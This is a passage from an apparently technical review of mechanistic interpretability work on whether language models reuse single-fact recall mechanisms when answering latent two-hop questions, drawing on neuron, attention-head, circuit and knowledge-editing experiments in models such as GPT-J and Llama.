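Even if the MLP result holds, single-fact recall may still use layers 17 to 21. The intervention removes only the direction of the entity's name. It leaves anything else the vector holds about Lennon, such as features for the Beatles or for British musicians, and upper MLP layers could use those features to retrieve Ono. In single-fact recall, attention heads may bring such features to the final position without the name. Removing the name would then have no effect, even if the same MLP layers completed the lookup in both single-fact and two-hop recall.

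The comparison also confounds depth with position. Zhang and colleagues tested the final position in both kinds of question. They relied on Meng and colleagues and related work for the claim that single facts come from shallow layers at the subject's position. But in the four-stage account of Yu and colleagues, recall for a named subject uses the shallow layers and then the deep ones. If that also holds for GPT-J, recall for the bridge entity differs by skipping some or all of the shallow layers.

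There is some evidence for this in GPT-J itself. *ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) ranks GPT-J's layers by how much their outputs at the final position contributed to the answers to single-fact questions. For facts about nationality and continents, the nine most important MLP layers in each case were all between layers 15 and 26, a range that includes every layer where Zhang and colleagues saw an effect for the second hop. The rankings for the other six kinds of fact are less trustworthy because the published lists of MLP layers contain nearly the same numbers as the lists of attention layers, which may be an error.

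In at least one model, Llama 2 7B, the subject's name does appear at the final position. Li and colleagues applied the logit lens to single-fact questions and found the name there in the middle layers, before the answer, much as the bridge appeared in two-hop questions. They took this as a sign that the two processes are aligned. They did not remove the name from the single-fact runs, so the model may carry it there without using it. But the pattern that Zhang and colleagues treated as special to two-hop questions also occurs in this model's ordinary recall.

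The deep layers therefore probably take part in both kinds of recall. A finding in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, is compatible with this. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 two-hop questions that found a cluster of important MLP layers between layers 17 and 22, and suggests that the cluster may combine facts. The analysis covered only two-hop questions, so the cluster might be equally important when the prompt names the subject.

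### Query neurons and value neurons

The same layer can take part in both kinds of recall through different neurons. *ACE* is more informative on this point because it analyzes individual MLP neurons, in GPT-J and the newer Qwen3 8B. One of the two roles it distinguishes is that of value neurons, which directly raise the probability of the answer. *ACE* scores them by the increase in log probability, the same measure Yu and colleagues used.

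Query neurons activate value neurons in later layers by adding a vector v to the residual stream that matches the value neurons' keys. The match with a value neuron's key k is scored by the inner product v · k. Query neurons need not directly increase the answer's probability. In the proposed account, the bridge entity acts through query neurons, which activate the value neurons that hold the answer.

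In GPT-J, the activity of query neurons rose one or two layers before that of value neurons. When Yang, Fan and colleagues disabled the 100 highest-scoring query neurons in a layer, performance on two-hop questions fell by 46.2% for layer 16 and 61.9% for layer 18. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18 and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, but by only 12 across the rest of the network.

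These are large effects from a small number of neurons, and the layers agree well with those of Zhang and colleagues. But the experiment does not establish that the query neurons represent the bridge. The score selects neurons for their ability to activate value neurons, so it would also pick out neurons that represent the relation "spouse", or neurons that respond to Lennon and "spouse" together. Disabling the query neurons silenced value neurons, which is unsurprising given how they were selected. A better test would swap the activity of the query neurons between questions with different bridges and see whether the answer changed to match.

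Query neurons also appear in single-fact recall. When Yang, Fan and colleagues traced Qwen3 8B on "Tim Duncan plays the sport of", they found a query neuron in layer 15 whose highest-scoring words were unrelated to sport. They also found a value neuron in layer 18 that gave high scores to words such as "football" and "players", and another in layer 29 that gave a high score to "basketball". Single-fact and two-hop questions thus seem to involve the same sort of operation, in which some neurons activate others that hold the answer. This is reuse only in the weakest sense, since the two kinds of question could involve different neurons.

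They then disabled 27 neurons whose associated words included "basketball". Over 1,000 trials, the model was right only 3.2% of the time, compared with 59.4% when they disabled 27 other high-scoring neurons without such words. The paper's introduction presents this as evidence about multi-hop reasoning, but the prompt asks for one fact about a named player. Disabling the same 27 neurons for a two-hop question that leads to Duncan would have directly tested whether the weights are shared. Even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because neurons that promote the word "basketball" could contribute to any question with that answer.

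Some of the layer numbers are also in doubt. One passage puts GPT-J's query layers at 16 to 18 and its value layers at 28 to 30, although the model has only 28 layers. An appendix lists query layers 3 to 8 and value layers 26 to 28. The exact locations of the two groups of neurons are therefore uncertain, but the drop in performance does not depend on these lists.

### Which parts of a layer promote the answer?

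If the second hop reused the whole of single-fact recall, attention and MLP layers would probably contribute to the answer in similar proportions in both cases. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) measured these contributions for two-hop questions in six models. They excluded questions that a model could still answer with the first entity or the first relation removed, so shortcuts are less likely than in most of the other data sets.

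Biran and colleagues applied the logit lens to each attention and MLP update at the final position and checked whether the top word matched the word the model then produced. The table gives the share of correctly answered questions with a match, with the average layer of the first match in brackets.

| Model | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.5% (24.7) | 33.2% (25.2) |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.8% (32.0) | 68.5% (33.1) |
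| Llama 3 8B | 9.7% (26.7) | 17.6% (27.8) |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.9% (56.3) | 48.1% (68.0) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.5% (21.8) | 36.4% (20.5) |
| Pythia 12B | 27.9% (22.2) | 38.9% (22.4) |

MLP updates promoted the answer more often than attention updates did in every model, whereas Geva and colleagues had found the opposite for single facts in GPT-2. This difference may mean that the second hop depends on MLP layers while ordinary recall depends on attention. That would make sense if attention heads usually read an attribute already present in the enriched representation of a name, since a two-hop prompt doesn't name the bridge entity.

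The difference might instead come from the models. Biran and colleagues did not run single-fact questions through the same test, and Yu and colleagues report that upper MLP layers matter for single facts in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, both percentages are so low that the method missed the source of the answer for most questions.

The timing is also a problem. In Llama 2 7B, in the cases where Patchscopes could read the answer from the final position, it first did so at layer 16.2 on average. The answer first became the top word in the MLP updates about nine layers later. Many of these updates may have strengthened an answer that earlier layers had already found. If so, the numbers reflect how the model turns an answer into a prediction more than how it looks one up.

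Biran and colleagues moved away from their initial hypothesis that one module activates twice. They found that lower layers tend to resolve the first hop and middle to upper layers the second, and inferred that both groups of layers must be able to extract knowledge. This is compatible with the two hops using separate weights.

### Heads that carry the subject

Attention heads are better candidates for reuse than lower MLP layers, because a head that copies from "Lennon" might copy equally well from "Imagine" if the vector at that position represents Lennon.

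Lv and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that carry a country's name to the final position. The more strongly each head attended to the name, the more of it the head wrote there, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. This evidence comes only from single facts, so it is unknown whether the heads would also carry a country that the model had inferred.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, came closer to a direct comparison. A circuit here is the set of components and connections that a model needs for a given task. They treated each attention head and each whole MLP layer as a component, and tested the connections between them one at a time. For each connection e, they set its contribution to zero and calculated

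S(e) = log p(answer) − log p(answer without e)

The method scored connections one at a time and removed those below a threshold. In GPT-2 medium, circuits with less than a tenth of the connections kept over 70% of the model's performance on the facts used to build them. Random circuits of the same size had no success on new facts.

The circuit for "The official language of France is" included a head in layer 14 that attended from the final position to "France", and another that attended to the relation. The first head had already written some information about the answer before "French" became the top word after the layer 17 MLP. The probability of "France" at the final position stayed close to zero. This looks more like attribute extraction than the name copying that Lv and colleagues described, so even two GPT-2 family models may pass on a subject differently.

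Some heads appeared in the circuits of several relations. One in layer 7 was active for both official languages and official currencies, and one in layer 21 for cities, birthplaces and languages. Yao and colleagues connect this with work by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, who had found shared circuits in two tasks that involve picking out a word in the prompt and copying it. Reuse across tasks makes it plausible that a head that extracts languages also does so in a second hop, but a shared head may not contain the fact needed for the answer.

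For two-hop questions, Yao and colleagues considered cases where the model knew both facts and also answered the full question. They counted how much of each simpler circuit reappeared in the two-hop circuit:

overlap = (components in both circuits) / (components in the simpler circuit)

| Simpler circuit | Components that reappear | Connections that reappear |
|---|---|---|
| First-hop fact | 83.33% | 63.20% |
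| Second-hop fact | 70.27% | 45.27% |
| Merged relation | 71.42% | 49.42% |

The last row covers relations that combine both hops into one, such as "mother tongue", which can stand for the language of a person's home country. Yao and colleagues concluded that the model reuses much of the single-fact circuit, especially the heads that move information from the subject.

The 70% overlap is weaker evidence than it looks because Yao and colleagues don't report how much overlap to expect by chance. That amount depends on the size of the two-hop circuit. If the circuit contained 60% of all components, a random selection would overlap with it by 60% on average. In a separate comparison, they found about 70% overlap between the circuits for a relation and its reverse, so a figure of this size may be common among related questions.

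Some overlap is also inevitable because the direct question has the same relation and answer as the second hop of the two-hop question. Components that respond to "spouse" or promote "Yoko Ono" could appear in both circuits even if the model computed the answer in different ways. Each MLP layer counts as one component, so two circuits can share a layer but use entirely different neurons in it. Comparing connections is stricter, and fewer than half of those in the second-hop circuit reappeared.

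GPT-2 and TinyLlama may also have used shortcuts to answer some two-hop questions in one step. They could still answer some of them after Yao and colleagues deleted the words for the first relation, leaving prompts like "The spouse of Imagine is". The merged-relation circuits also overlapped with the two-hop circuits slightly more than the second-hop circuits did. Overall, the study makes shared heads likely in small models, but provides little evidence that the second hop uses the same stored fact.

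### Moving attention outputs between the two forms

Li and colleagues took two-hop questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts, and ran each one alongside the direct question about its second fact. They then replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer in the two-hop run with the matching output from the direct run, either at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge or at the final position. The probability of the correct answer rose most when they replaced the attention output at the final position in layer 18 or 19. These layers lie within the range where removing the bridge's name had done the most harm.

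The rest of the network can evidently use output transplanted from ordinary recall into the middle of a two-hop run, which suggests that attention writes its results in a similar form in both cases. But in the direct run, the heads can extract attributes from the enriched name, so the transplanted output may already contain the answer. The later layers would then not need to look it up.

A second experiment suggests that the output also contains information about the bridge entity. Li and colleagues changed the attention weights so that the input from the two-hop run produced the output from the direct run. They made each change using one question, then tested the changed model on other questions with the same first hop but a different second relation. In Llama 2 7B, the probability of the correct answer rose by 127% on average for the other questions, compared with 1,700% for the original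 question.

In one example, the weight change used a question about the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional detective. It also changed the model's answer about where that creator died, from Paris to Baltimore, which is correct for Edgar Allan Poe. A stronger signal for "American" might have ruled out Paris, but it would not by itself single out Baltimore. The much larger gain for the original question suggests that most of what the change added was specific to that question's answer. The experiment also concerns whole attention layers in questions the model had failed, so we can't use it to identify which heads a successful second hop uses.

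### Head rankings in larger models

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, examined individual heads in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, using questions in five languages. They kept only questions for which the model knew both facts and failed both shortcut tests. They estimated how important each head was for the first-hop question, the two-hop question and the direct second-hop question. After putting the three sets of estimates on a common scale, written z, they combined them:

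score = z(first hop) + z(two-hop) − z(direct second hop)

The subtraction should give high scores to heads that matter when the model has to infer the bridge but not when the prompt names it. Kim and colleagues kept the high-scoring heads that were important in all five languages and whose individual removal made correct answers less likely. This left 70 of the 5,120 heads in Llama and 42 in Qwen.

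Replacing the outputs of the selected heads with their averages raised the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer by 1.68 to 2.07 in Llama and by 0.84 to 1.15 in Qwen. Doing the same to random heads from the same layers raised it by at most 0.053, so the selected heads matter for two-hop questions. Kim and colleagues did not run this test on direct questions about the second fact, so it doesn't show that the heads are specific to two-hop reasoning.

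The paper's own checks suggest that many of these heads also matter for single-hop questions. Ranking heads by two-hop importance alone gave nearly the same order as the full score, with a correlation of 0.962. When only direct second-hop importance was subtracted from two-hop importance, leaving out the first-hop term, the correlation with the full score fell to 0.328. This drop would be expected if the same heads are important in all three kinds of question, because subtracting one ranking from a nearly identical one leaves mostly noise.

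A rough calculation supports this reading. If each pair of the three sets of estimates has correlation r, the full score correlates with the two-hop estimates at 1/√(3 − 2r). The reported 0.962 implies an r of about 0.96, which would give a correlation of about 0.27 for the version without the first-hop term, not far from the reported 0.328.

Kim and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the extra terms narrow the selection to heads specific to chaining facts. The terms do shrink the initial pool, from 305 heads to 191 in Llama. But a head that is very important for all three kinds of question still scores high, because its first-hop and second-hop terms roughly cancel, leaving its two-hop term. The selected heads may therefore include many that also help recall single facts.

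If the rankings are as similar as they seem, this is the best available evidence that large models use the same heads for both forms of a question. However, heads that help with almost any question, for example by detecting the instruction to answer briefly, would also make the rankings similar. Comparing these rankings with rankings from unrelated questions in the same format would show how much of the similarity is due to recalling facts.

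### The comparison that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would pair two-hop questions that pass the tests for shortcuts with direct questions about their second facts. For both "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is", researchers would measure how much the answer depends on each attention head and MLP neuron at each token position. They would then compare the overlap between the two questions with two baselines. A question about someone else's spouse would reveal components that handle the relation, and a different question with the answer "Yoko Ono" would reveal components that promote her name. Overlap beyond both baselines would be evidence that the two questions use the same components to link Lennon to Ono.

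The next step would be to disable the components that matter for the direct question and see whether the two-hop answer also gets worse, and then to do the reverse. The model would still need to complete "The performer of Imagine is" correctly, because otherwise damage to the first hop could look like damage to the second. Disabling an equal number of random components from the same layers would provide a control.

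No published study appears to have done all of this in a pretrained model. Yao and colleagues measured overlap, but without baselines or tests on individual neurons. Kim and colleagues estimated head importance for both forms, but tested the selected heads only on two-hop questions. *ACE* includes neuron experiments on both kinds of question, but none disables the same neurons in both.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* describes a simpler experiment on a transformer trained from scratch, which blocks attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, the experiment blocks attention from the relation to the subject, and for two-hop questions, from the second relation to the first. The upper layers did not need access to the subject's position to answer single facts, while blocking the lower layers had almost no effect on two-hop accuracy. Single-fact and two-hop questions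 therefore relied on attention in different layers of that model. The paper attributes this to training on single facts, which taught the upper layers only to turn an answer the lower layers had already found into an output word. In pretrained models such as Llama 2 7B, the upper layers seem to do more in single-fact recall, so the separation may be less complete.

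## Does changing a stored fact also change its use as a second hop?

Knowledge edits test more directly whether a model uses the same stored copy of a fact for single-fact questions and for second hops. An edit changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a question about one fact. If the model looks up that fact in the same place during a two-hop question, its answer to the two-hop question should change too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes Spain's capital from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

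### How an edit enters the weights

Most of the relevant experiments use locate-then-edit methods, which pick out layers that seem to hold facts and then calculate a change to their weights. The best known is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing. ROME changes a single MLP layer, while MEMIT and PMET spread the change over several. All three normally target fairly early layers, using the vector at the last token of the subject's name.

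If W is the matrix of an MLP layer's stored vectors and c the list of coefficients that the input gives them, the layer's output is Wc. The coefficients at "Spain", written c\*, act as the key for the edit. The method searches for an output m\* that makes the model complete "The capital city of Spain is" with "Hartford", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after a neutral prompt such as "Spain is a". It then adds this change to W:

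ΔW = (m\* − Wc\*) c\*ᵀ (C + c\*c\*ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C summarises the coefficients from a large sample of ordinary text, for which the layer should behave as before. For any other input, with coefficients c, the output of the layer changes by

(m\* − Wc\*) × g(c), where g(c) = c\*ᵀ (C + c\*c\*ᵀ)⁻¹ c

The edit therefore always adds the same vector, scaled by a number g(c). If the method works as intended, g(c) is close to 1 for inputs that resemble "Spain" at that layer and close to 0 for most others, so the model doesn't also name Hartford as the capital of France. But a two-hop question can trigger the edit only if a vector resembling the one for "Spain" passes through the edited layers.

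### Editing the first hop and the second

Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of about 300 two-hop questions from MQuAKE. The edited fact was the first hop in one set, as in "The mayor of the capital city of Spain is", and the second hop in the other, as in "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". They used PMET to edit layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and worded each item both as a question and as a sentence to complete (the cloze format). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where the correct answer is the old one before the edit and the new one after it.

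| Format | Model | Edited fact is the first hop | Edited fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Unedited | 50.62 | 41.72 |
| Question | After PMET | 64.29 | 2.93 |
| Cloze | Unedited | 20.31 | 18.63 |
| Cloze | After PMET | 43.37 | 4.60 |

The unedited model did nearly as well on the second set of questions as on the first, so harder questions alone don't explain the large drop after editing. The correct answers differ before and after the edit, so the increase for first-hop edits doesn't mean that editing improved the model's reasoning.

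A second-hop edit also seems to have an advantage, because it promotes the correct answer itself, "Hartford", whereas after a first-hop edit the model still has to find Hartford's mayor. An accuracy of 2.93% therefore suggests that the edit hardly took effect. Results on the larger MQuAKE-3K set, which includes questions with up to four hops and several edits, are consistent with this. When the edits came at the end of the chain, the model gave the old answer 44.27% of the time before editing with PMET and 41.85% afterwards. When they came at the start, the rate fell from 38.43% to 23.60%.

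Shortcuts, such as a direct link from Barcelona to Madrid, could explain much of this, because Zhang and colleagues did not exclude shortcut questions from the comparison. This is less of a problem for first-hop questions because they name Spain, so the edit is active whichever route the model takes.

The edits themselves may also have been fragile. When prompted to write out its reasoning, GPT-J edited with PMET still gave the new answer in only 11.91% of cases where the edited fact came at the end of the chain, and gave the old answer in 43.22%. If the model writes "Spain" before recalling its capital, that should trigger the edit, wherever the fact is stored. Part of the failure may come from GPT-J's weak written reasoning, or from edits that work on short prompts but not in longer ones.

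The asymmetry is also not universal. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) scored the two positions separately in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For example, after editing a model to give the musician Prince a new sibling, they asked for that sibling's profession (edited fact as first hop) and for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince (edited fact as second hop). They counted only edits that had worked on the direct question. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 37.9% for the first hop and 37.7% for the second, and MEMIT scored 35.3% and 39.1%.

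MEMIT's averages conceal large differences between types of fact:

| Edited facts | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Recently added to Wikidata | 30.3% | 46.2% |
| Random, mostly about obscure subjects | 30.5% | 49.8% |
| About popular subjects | 45.2% | 21.2% |

Only the popular subjects show the asymmetry that Zhang and colleagues found. This may be because GPT-2 XL had stored strong old facts about those subjects but little or nothing about the others. A second copy of the old fact or a shortcut could compete with the edit, and both are more likely for famous people and places. But the results for the less popular subjects show that an edit made with a named subject can affect the second hop, unless the edit only made the new answer more likely for any question with the same relation.

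### Adding an edit in the deeper layers

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to deeper MLP layers, which they say still hold the old fact and supply it when the subject is a bridge entity. They infer this from their earlier experiments on removing the bridge's name. Their remedy, IFMET, makes two edits. The first is an ordinary PMET edit in layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J. The second changes layers 16 to 20, using the vector at the final position of a two-hop prompt. They build these prompts by searching Wikidata for facts whose answer is the edited subject, such as Barcelona being in Spain, and combining them with the edited fact.

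On MQuAKE-3K, with written reasoning, IFMET raised GPT-J's accuracy from 17.04% to 31.01%. The gain was largest when the edits came at the end of the chain, where accuracy rose from 11.91% to 35.15%. The researchers then removed or changed one part of the method at a time and tested each version on a subset of the questions. The direct score in the table below is the percentage of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the old one when the prompt names the subject.

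| Version | GPT-J: multi-hop accuracy | GPT-J: direct score | Llama 2 7B: multi-hop accuracy | Llama 2 7B: direct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMET alone | 15.94 | 88.21 | 16.38 | 87.77 |
| Full IFMET | 28.38 | 99.56 | 28.38 | 99.78 |
| Without the first edit | 23.14 | 66.59 | 25.76 | 56.55 |
| Second edit uses a single-fact prompt | 17.69 | 100.00 | 19.43 | 98.68 |
| Second edit changes early layers | 15.07 | 99.56 | 15.28 | 96.72 |
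| Second edit is not at the final position | 18.12 | 88.21 | 15.72 | 88.86 |

The second edit needed the deep layers, the final position and the two-hop prompt. Leaving out any one of these removed most or all of the gain in both models.

In GPT-J, IFMET left fewer neighbouring facts unchanged than PMET did (69.87% against 78.60%). IFMET's gain may overstate how well the new fact spreads to other questions, because Zhang and colleagues describe no step that keeps a test question's own first hop out of the editing prompts. If the prompts included it, the second edit could have taught the model to go straight from Barcelona to Hartford without changing what it retrieves for Spain in general.

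### A second copy, or a key that does not match?

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the asymmetry. It describes an edit as a gate that opens only for the vector of the named subject. If the model first represents the entity after the edited layers, the gate stays closed and the model gives the old answer. In the formula above, g(c) would stay near zero throughout layers 3 to 8.

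This explanation doesn't require a second copy of the fact. Suppose that layer 18 normally supplies Spain's capital for both kinds of question. An edit in layer 5 could add so much "Hartford" to the vector at "Spain" that it outweighs layer 18's contribution in the direct question. In the two-hop question, where the country emerges later, layer 18 would still supply "Madrid". The two answers would then differ, even though layer 18 supplied both before the edit.

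Most of the ablation results fit both explanations. A two-hop prompt is useless for editing early layers because the final position has not yet received the bridge, Spain, so the edit has no information about Spain to use as a key. This would be true wherever the model stores Spain's capital. The second edit works in layers 16 to 20, which shows that a change there can control the answer, but the old answer may have come from other layers.

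Replacing the two-hop prompt with a single-fact prompt is more informative. If the deep layers held a second copy of the fact that both kinds of prompt could retrieve, editing those layers with "The capital city of Spain is" should also have changed the two-hop answer. But accuracy rose by less than two points in GPT-J and about three in Llama 2 7B. Editing deep layers is therefore not enough, and the vector that triggers the edit seems to matter too. However, the first edit had usually already made "Hartford" the likely answer to the direct prompt, so the second may have had little left to change. Omitting the first edit would have made the test cleaner.

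The best evidence of sharing comes from the version without the first edit, in which Zhang and colleagues edited only the deep layers, using prompts that never named the subject. The new answer still became more probable than the old one in 66.59% of direct questions in GPT-J. This would not happen if the lookups were strictly separate. Direct questions probably use some of the same deep-layer mechanisms, as the four-stage account of single-fact recall suggests. But the edit was imprecise. It left only 62.61% of neighbouring facts unchanged, and its success rate on rephrased direct questions was 41.48%, compared with 85.59% for PMET. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be a general increase in the new answer's probability.

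Yao and colleagues also tested whether depth matters by comparing ROME with WISE, a method that adds edited weights to a late layer and switches to them when the input seems to concern an edited fact. They report the following scores by the position of the edited fact.

| Method | Model | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, early layer | Llama 3 8B | 16.66 | 7.81 |
| ROME, early layer | Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.57 | 8.33 |
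| WISE, late layer | Llama 3 8B | 49.85 | 67.36 |
| WISE, late layer | Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.33 | 33.59 |

The early edit worked better for the first hop and the late edit for the second, as both explanations predict. But the difference for ROME in Qwen is small, much smaller than the near-total asymmetry found with PMET in GPT-J.

WISE's second-hop scores are harder to reconcile with the ablations of IFMET. The paper mentions no two-hop prompts for WISE, yet its late-layer edit often changed the two-hop answer. In Llama 3 8B, the late vectors for single-hop and two-hop questions may be similar enough to trigger the same edit, or WISE may switch to its edited weights too readily. Its first-hop score in Llama is also surprisingly high, since an edit near the top of the network leaves few layers for another lookup. The model may have written out the intermediate answer in some cases, which would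 make this a poor measure of latent reasoning.

### Editing more of the network

Yao and colleagues' method, also called CaKE, avoids choosing a layer. They fine-tune the model on short tasks that require the new fact at different stages of reasoning. If a person's citizenship changes to Japan, one task says that this person wears green and asks for the citizenship of the person in green. Another gives page numbers for several countries and asks for the page that covers the person's country of citizenship. They use LoRA, which trains small added matrices, in every layer, and also test plain LoRA on the new facts without these tasks. The results below are multi-hop accuracies on MQuAKE-CF, which uses invented changes to facts, and MQuAKE-T, which uses real changes over time.

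| Method | Llama 3 8B, CF | Llama 3 8B, T | Qwen 2.5 7B, CF | Qwen 2.5 7B, T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 17.6 | 8.4 | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| MEMIT | 11.5 | 3.7 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
| WISE | 24.0 | 62.9 | 9.8 | 36.5 |
| IFMET | 23.2 | 46.1 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Plain LoRA | 27.6 | 66.0 | 24.9 | 28.6 |
| CaKE | 57.3 | 81.4 | 61.4 | 87.8 |

CaKE did best in every column. IFMET's code was not available, so its figures come from a reimplementation, and the original might do better. CaKE's advantage doesn't show whether the model had one copy of the fact or two, because training changes all layers at once. The tasks also differ from a latent second hop in an important way, because the person in green is named earlier in the prompt and attention can reach the vector of a written name.

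Plain LoRA may be more revealing, because it trains on the new facts alone. In Llama 3 70B it reached 53.2% on MQuAKE-CF and 90.6% on MQuAKE-T, compared with CaKE's 65.4% and 94.6%. At least in a large model, learning a fact from direct statements can be enough to use it in longer chains. This makes it less likely that the two uses are separate in principle, and more likely that part of the asymmetry comes from narrow edits to a few layers. But these results are not broken down by the position of the edited fact, so good performance on first hops could have raised the scores.

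*ACE* is more selective. It edits the layers that contain the most important query neurons and value neurons, which in Yang and colleagues' account trigger and hold the answer respectively. On their version of MQuAKE-3K, ACE's average accuracy was 46.45% in GPT-J and 58.24% in Qwen3 8B. The paper emphasises the comparison with PMET, which scored 37.01% and 20.78%, but MEMIT did better than PMET in GPT-J, with 38.58%, and ROME did better in Qwen3, with 28.79%. On GPT-J questions with a single edited fact, MEMIT beat ACE by 64.30% to 45.26%.

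Leaving out the two most important value layers reduced ACE's accuracy to 33.97% in GPT-J and 34.68% in Qwen3. Leaving out the three most important query layers reduced it to 38.78% in GPT-J and 45.26% in Qwen3. Editing more layers with the older methods barely helped. PMET's accuracy in Qwen3, for example, rose only from 20.92% with six layers to 21.14% with eight. The choice of layers therefore seems to matter more than their number.

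However, these results are weak evidence about reuse. The prompts encouraged written reasoning, which puts the bridge into the text, and the main results do not separate first-hop from second-hop edits. The paper is also inconsistent about how it makes the deep edits, since the main text mentions multi-hop prompts but the published algorithm uses a single-fact prompt. This matters because if edits made with a single-fact prompt reliably changed second-hop answers, that would be evidence against a mismatch between the keys.

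### Can an edit show where a fact is stored?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) raise an objection to all attempts to infer where a model stores facts from the effects of editing them. They used causal tracing to estimate where GPT-J stores each of 652 facts, then edited the facts in various layers with ROME. The edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

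Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model accumulates in others. In their view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. If so, finding where a model stores a fact is a different problem from finding where to edit it.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) strengthens the objection with evidence from another behaviour, truthfulness in Alpaca 7B. Wang and Veitch chose the 16 attention heads whose activity best distinguished true from false answers. The best possible edit to those heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the attention layers, but optimised edits to 16 random heads were often just as effective. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were enough. A successful edit therefore provides little or no evidence that the model normally uses that location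 for the behaviour.

This undermines the inference from IFMET's success to a second copy in layers 16 to 20. It also makes the original failure harder to interpret. If PMET's early edit overrides the old fact without replacing it, the old fact remains intact for any question that doesn't trigger the edit. The two-hop answer could stay the same even if the model had used a single copy for both questions before the edit, so the asymmetry shows only that the edit does not reach the second hop.

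Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give a partial reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They agree that editing the components chosen by causal tracing and similar methods, which judge components by their effect on the output, often works no better than editing the whole model. But they had more success editing the MLP layers that enrich the subject's representation. For facts about athletes, they found these layers by training classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors and noting where accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned only those layers in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

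The resulting edits held up better when Guo and colleagues changed the format to multiple choice, and the models were less likely to recover the old facts after retraining on half of those facts. Where an edit is made may therefore matter more for how far it generalises than for whether it works on the original prompt. Two-hop questions are a demanding test of generalisation, so the same approach might help distinguish a replaced fact from an overridden one. But the multiple-choice questions still named the athlete, so it is unclear whether these edits would also change the answer when the model has to infer who the athlete is.

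## Can the internally resolved bridge stand in for the entity's name?

Knowledge edits often fail to reach the second hop, and one proposed reason is that the vector for an inferred entity does not match a key made from the written name. The same mismatch could affect two-hop questions in an unedited model. Suppose a model has worked out internally that John Lennon performed "Imagine". The resulting vector may be enough for the model to write "John Lennon" if the question stops there, but not enough for it to look up his spouse.

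### Saying a name and looking it up

Writing a name and looking up a fact about it depend on different weights. The model writes "John Lennon" if the vector h at the final position has a high inner product with that name's output vector u, whereas an MLP layer retrieves a fact about Lennon only if h matches a stored key k. The architecture doesn't force u and k to point the same way. In a toy model with two-dimensional vectors, u could be (1, 0) and k could be (0, 1). The vector (5, 0) would then make the model write "John Lennon" with high probability but would not retrieve his spouse. If the written name entered the network as (0, 5), it would retrieve her.

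Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and u and k can overlap, so the mismatch is a matter of degree. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer from scratch for *DiscoLoop*. When they applied the logit lens to its internal vector, the bridge entity had a probability of almost 1, yet the vector's cosine similarity with the entity's input vector was only about 0.3 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated).

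In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) suggest that this kind of mismatch is why models often fail to chain facts they know. Lennon is an output when a model learns who performed "Imagine" and an input when it learns who his spouse is. Learning the two facts separately never requires one vector to play both roles, but answering a two-hop question does. Writing out the intermediate answer removes this problem, as it does the problem of layer order.

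### Chaining newly learned facts

The hypothesis came from fine-tuning experiments with invented facts, for which pretraining could not have supplied a shortcut. Balesni and colleagues made up 693 chains, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and phrased each question and answer in 30 ways. The training data included the single facts for every chain, along with the two-hop questions for 450 of them so that the models could learn to chain facts. The two-hop questions for the other 243 served as the test.

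Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and did well on the test questions when they could write out the intermediate step. When they couldn't, their accuracy stayed at chance. In the Llama and Qwen models, the correct answers were hardly more probable than answers shuffled between questions, so there was no sign of even a weak tendency toward the right city.

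A rival explanation is that fine-tuning might store the second fact in earlier layers than the first. But Balesni and colleagues argue that if facts were stored in layers at random, the order would be right about half the time and accuracy should be around 50%. They also tried to force the right order in Llama 3 8B by training layers 0 to 12 on the first-hop facts, then layers 12 to 24 on the second-hop facts, then all layers on two-hop questions, and repeating the three stages. The model still failed, and the correct answers became only slightly more probable.

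This experiment is imperfect because training in stages weakened single-fact recall, and the last stage could have moved facts between layers. But the result is what the format hypothesis predicts. The upper layers learned Hay's birthplace from prompts containing the name "Hay", so they would not necessarily recall it from a vector that the lower layers had produced as an answer.

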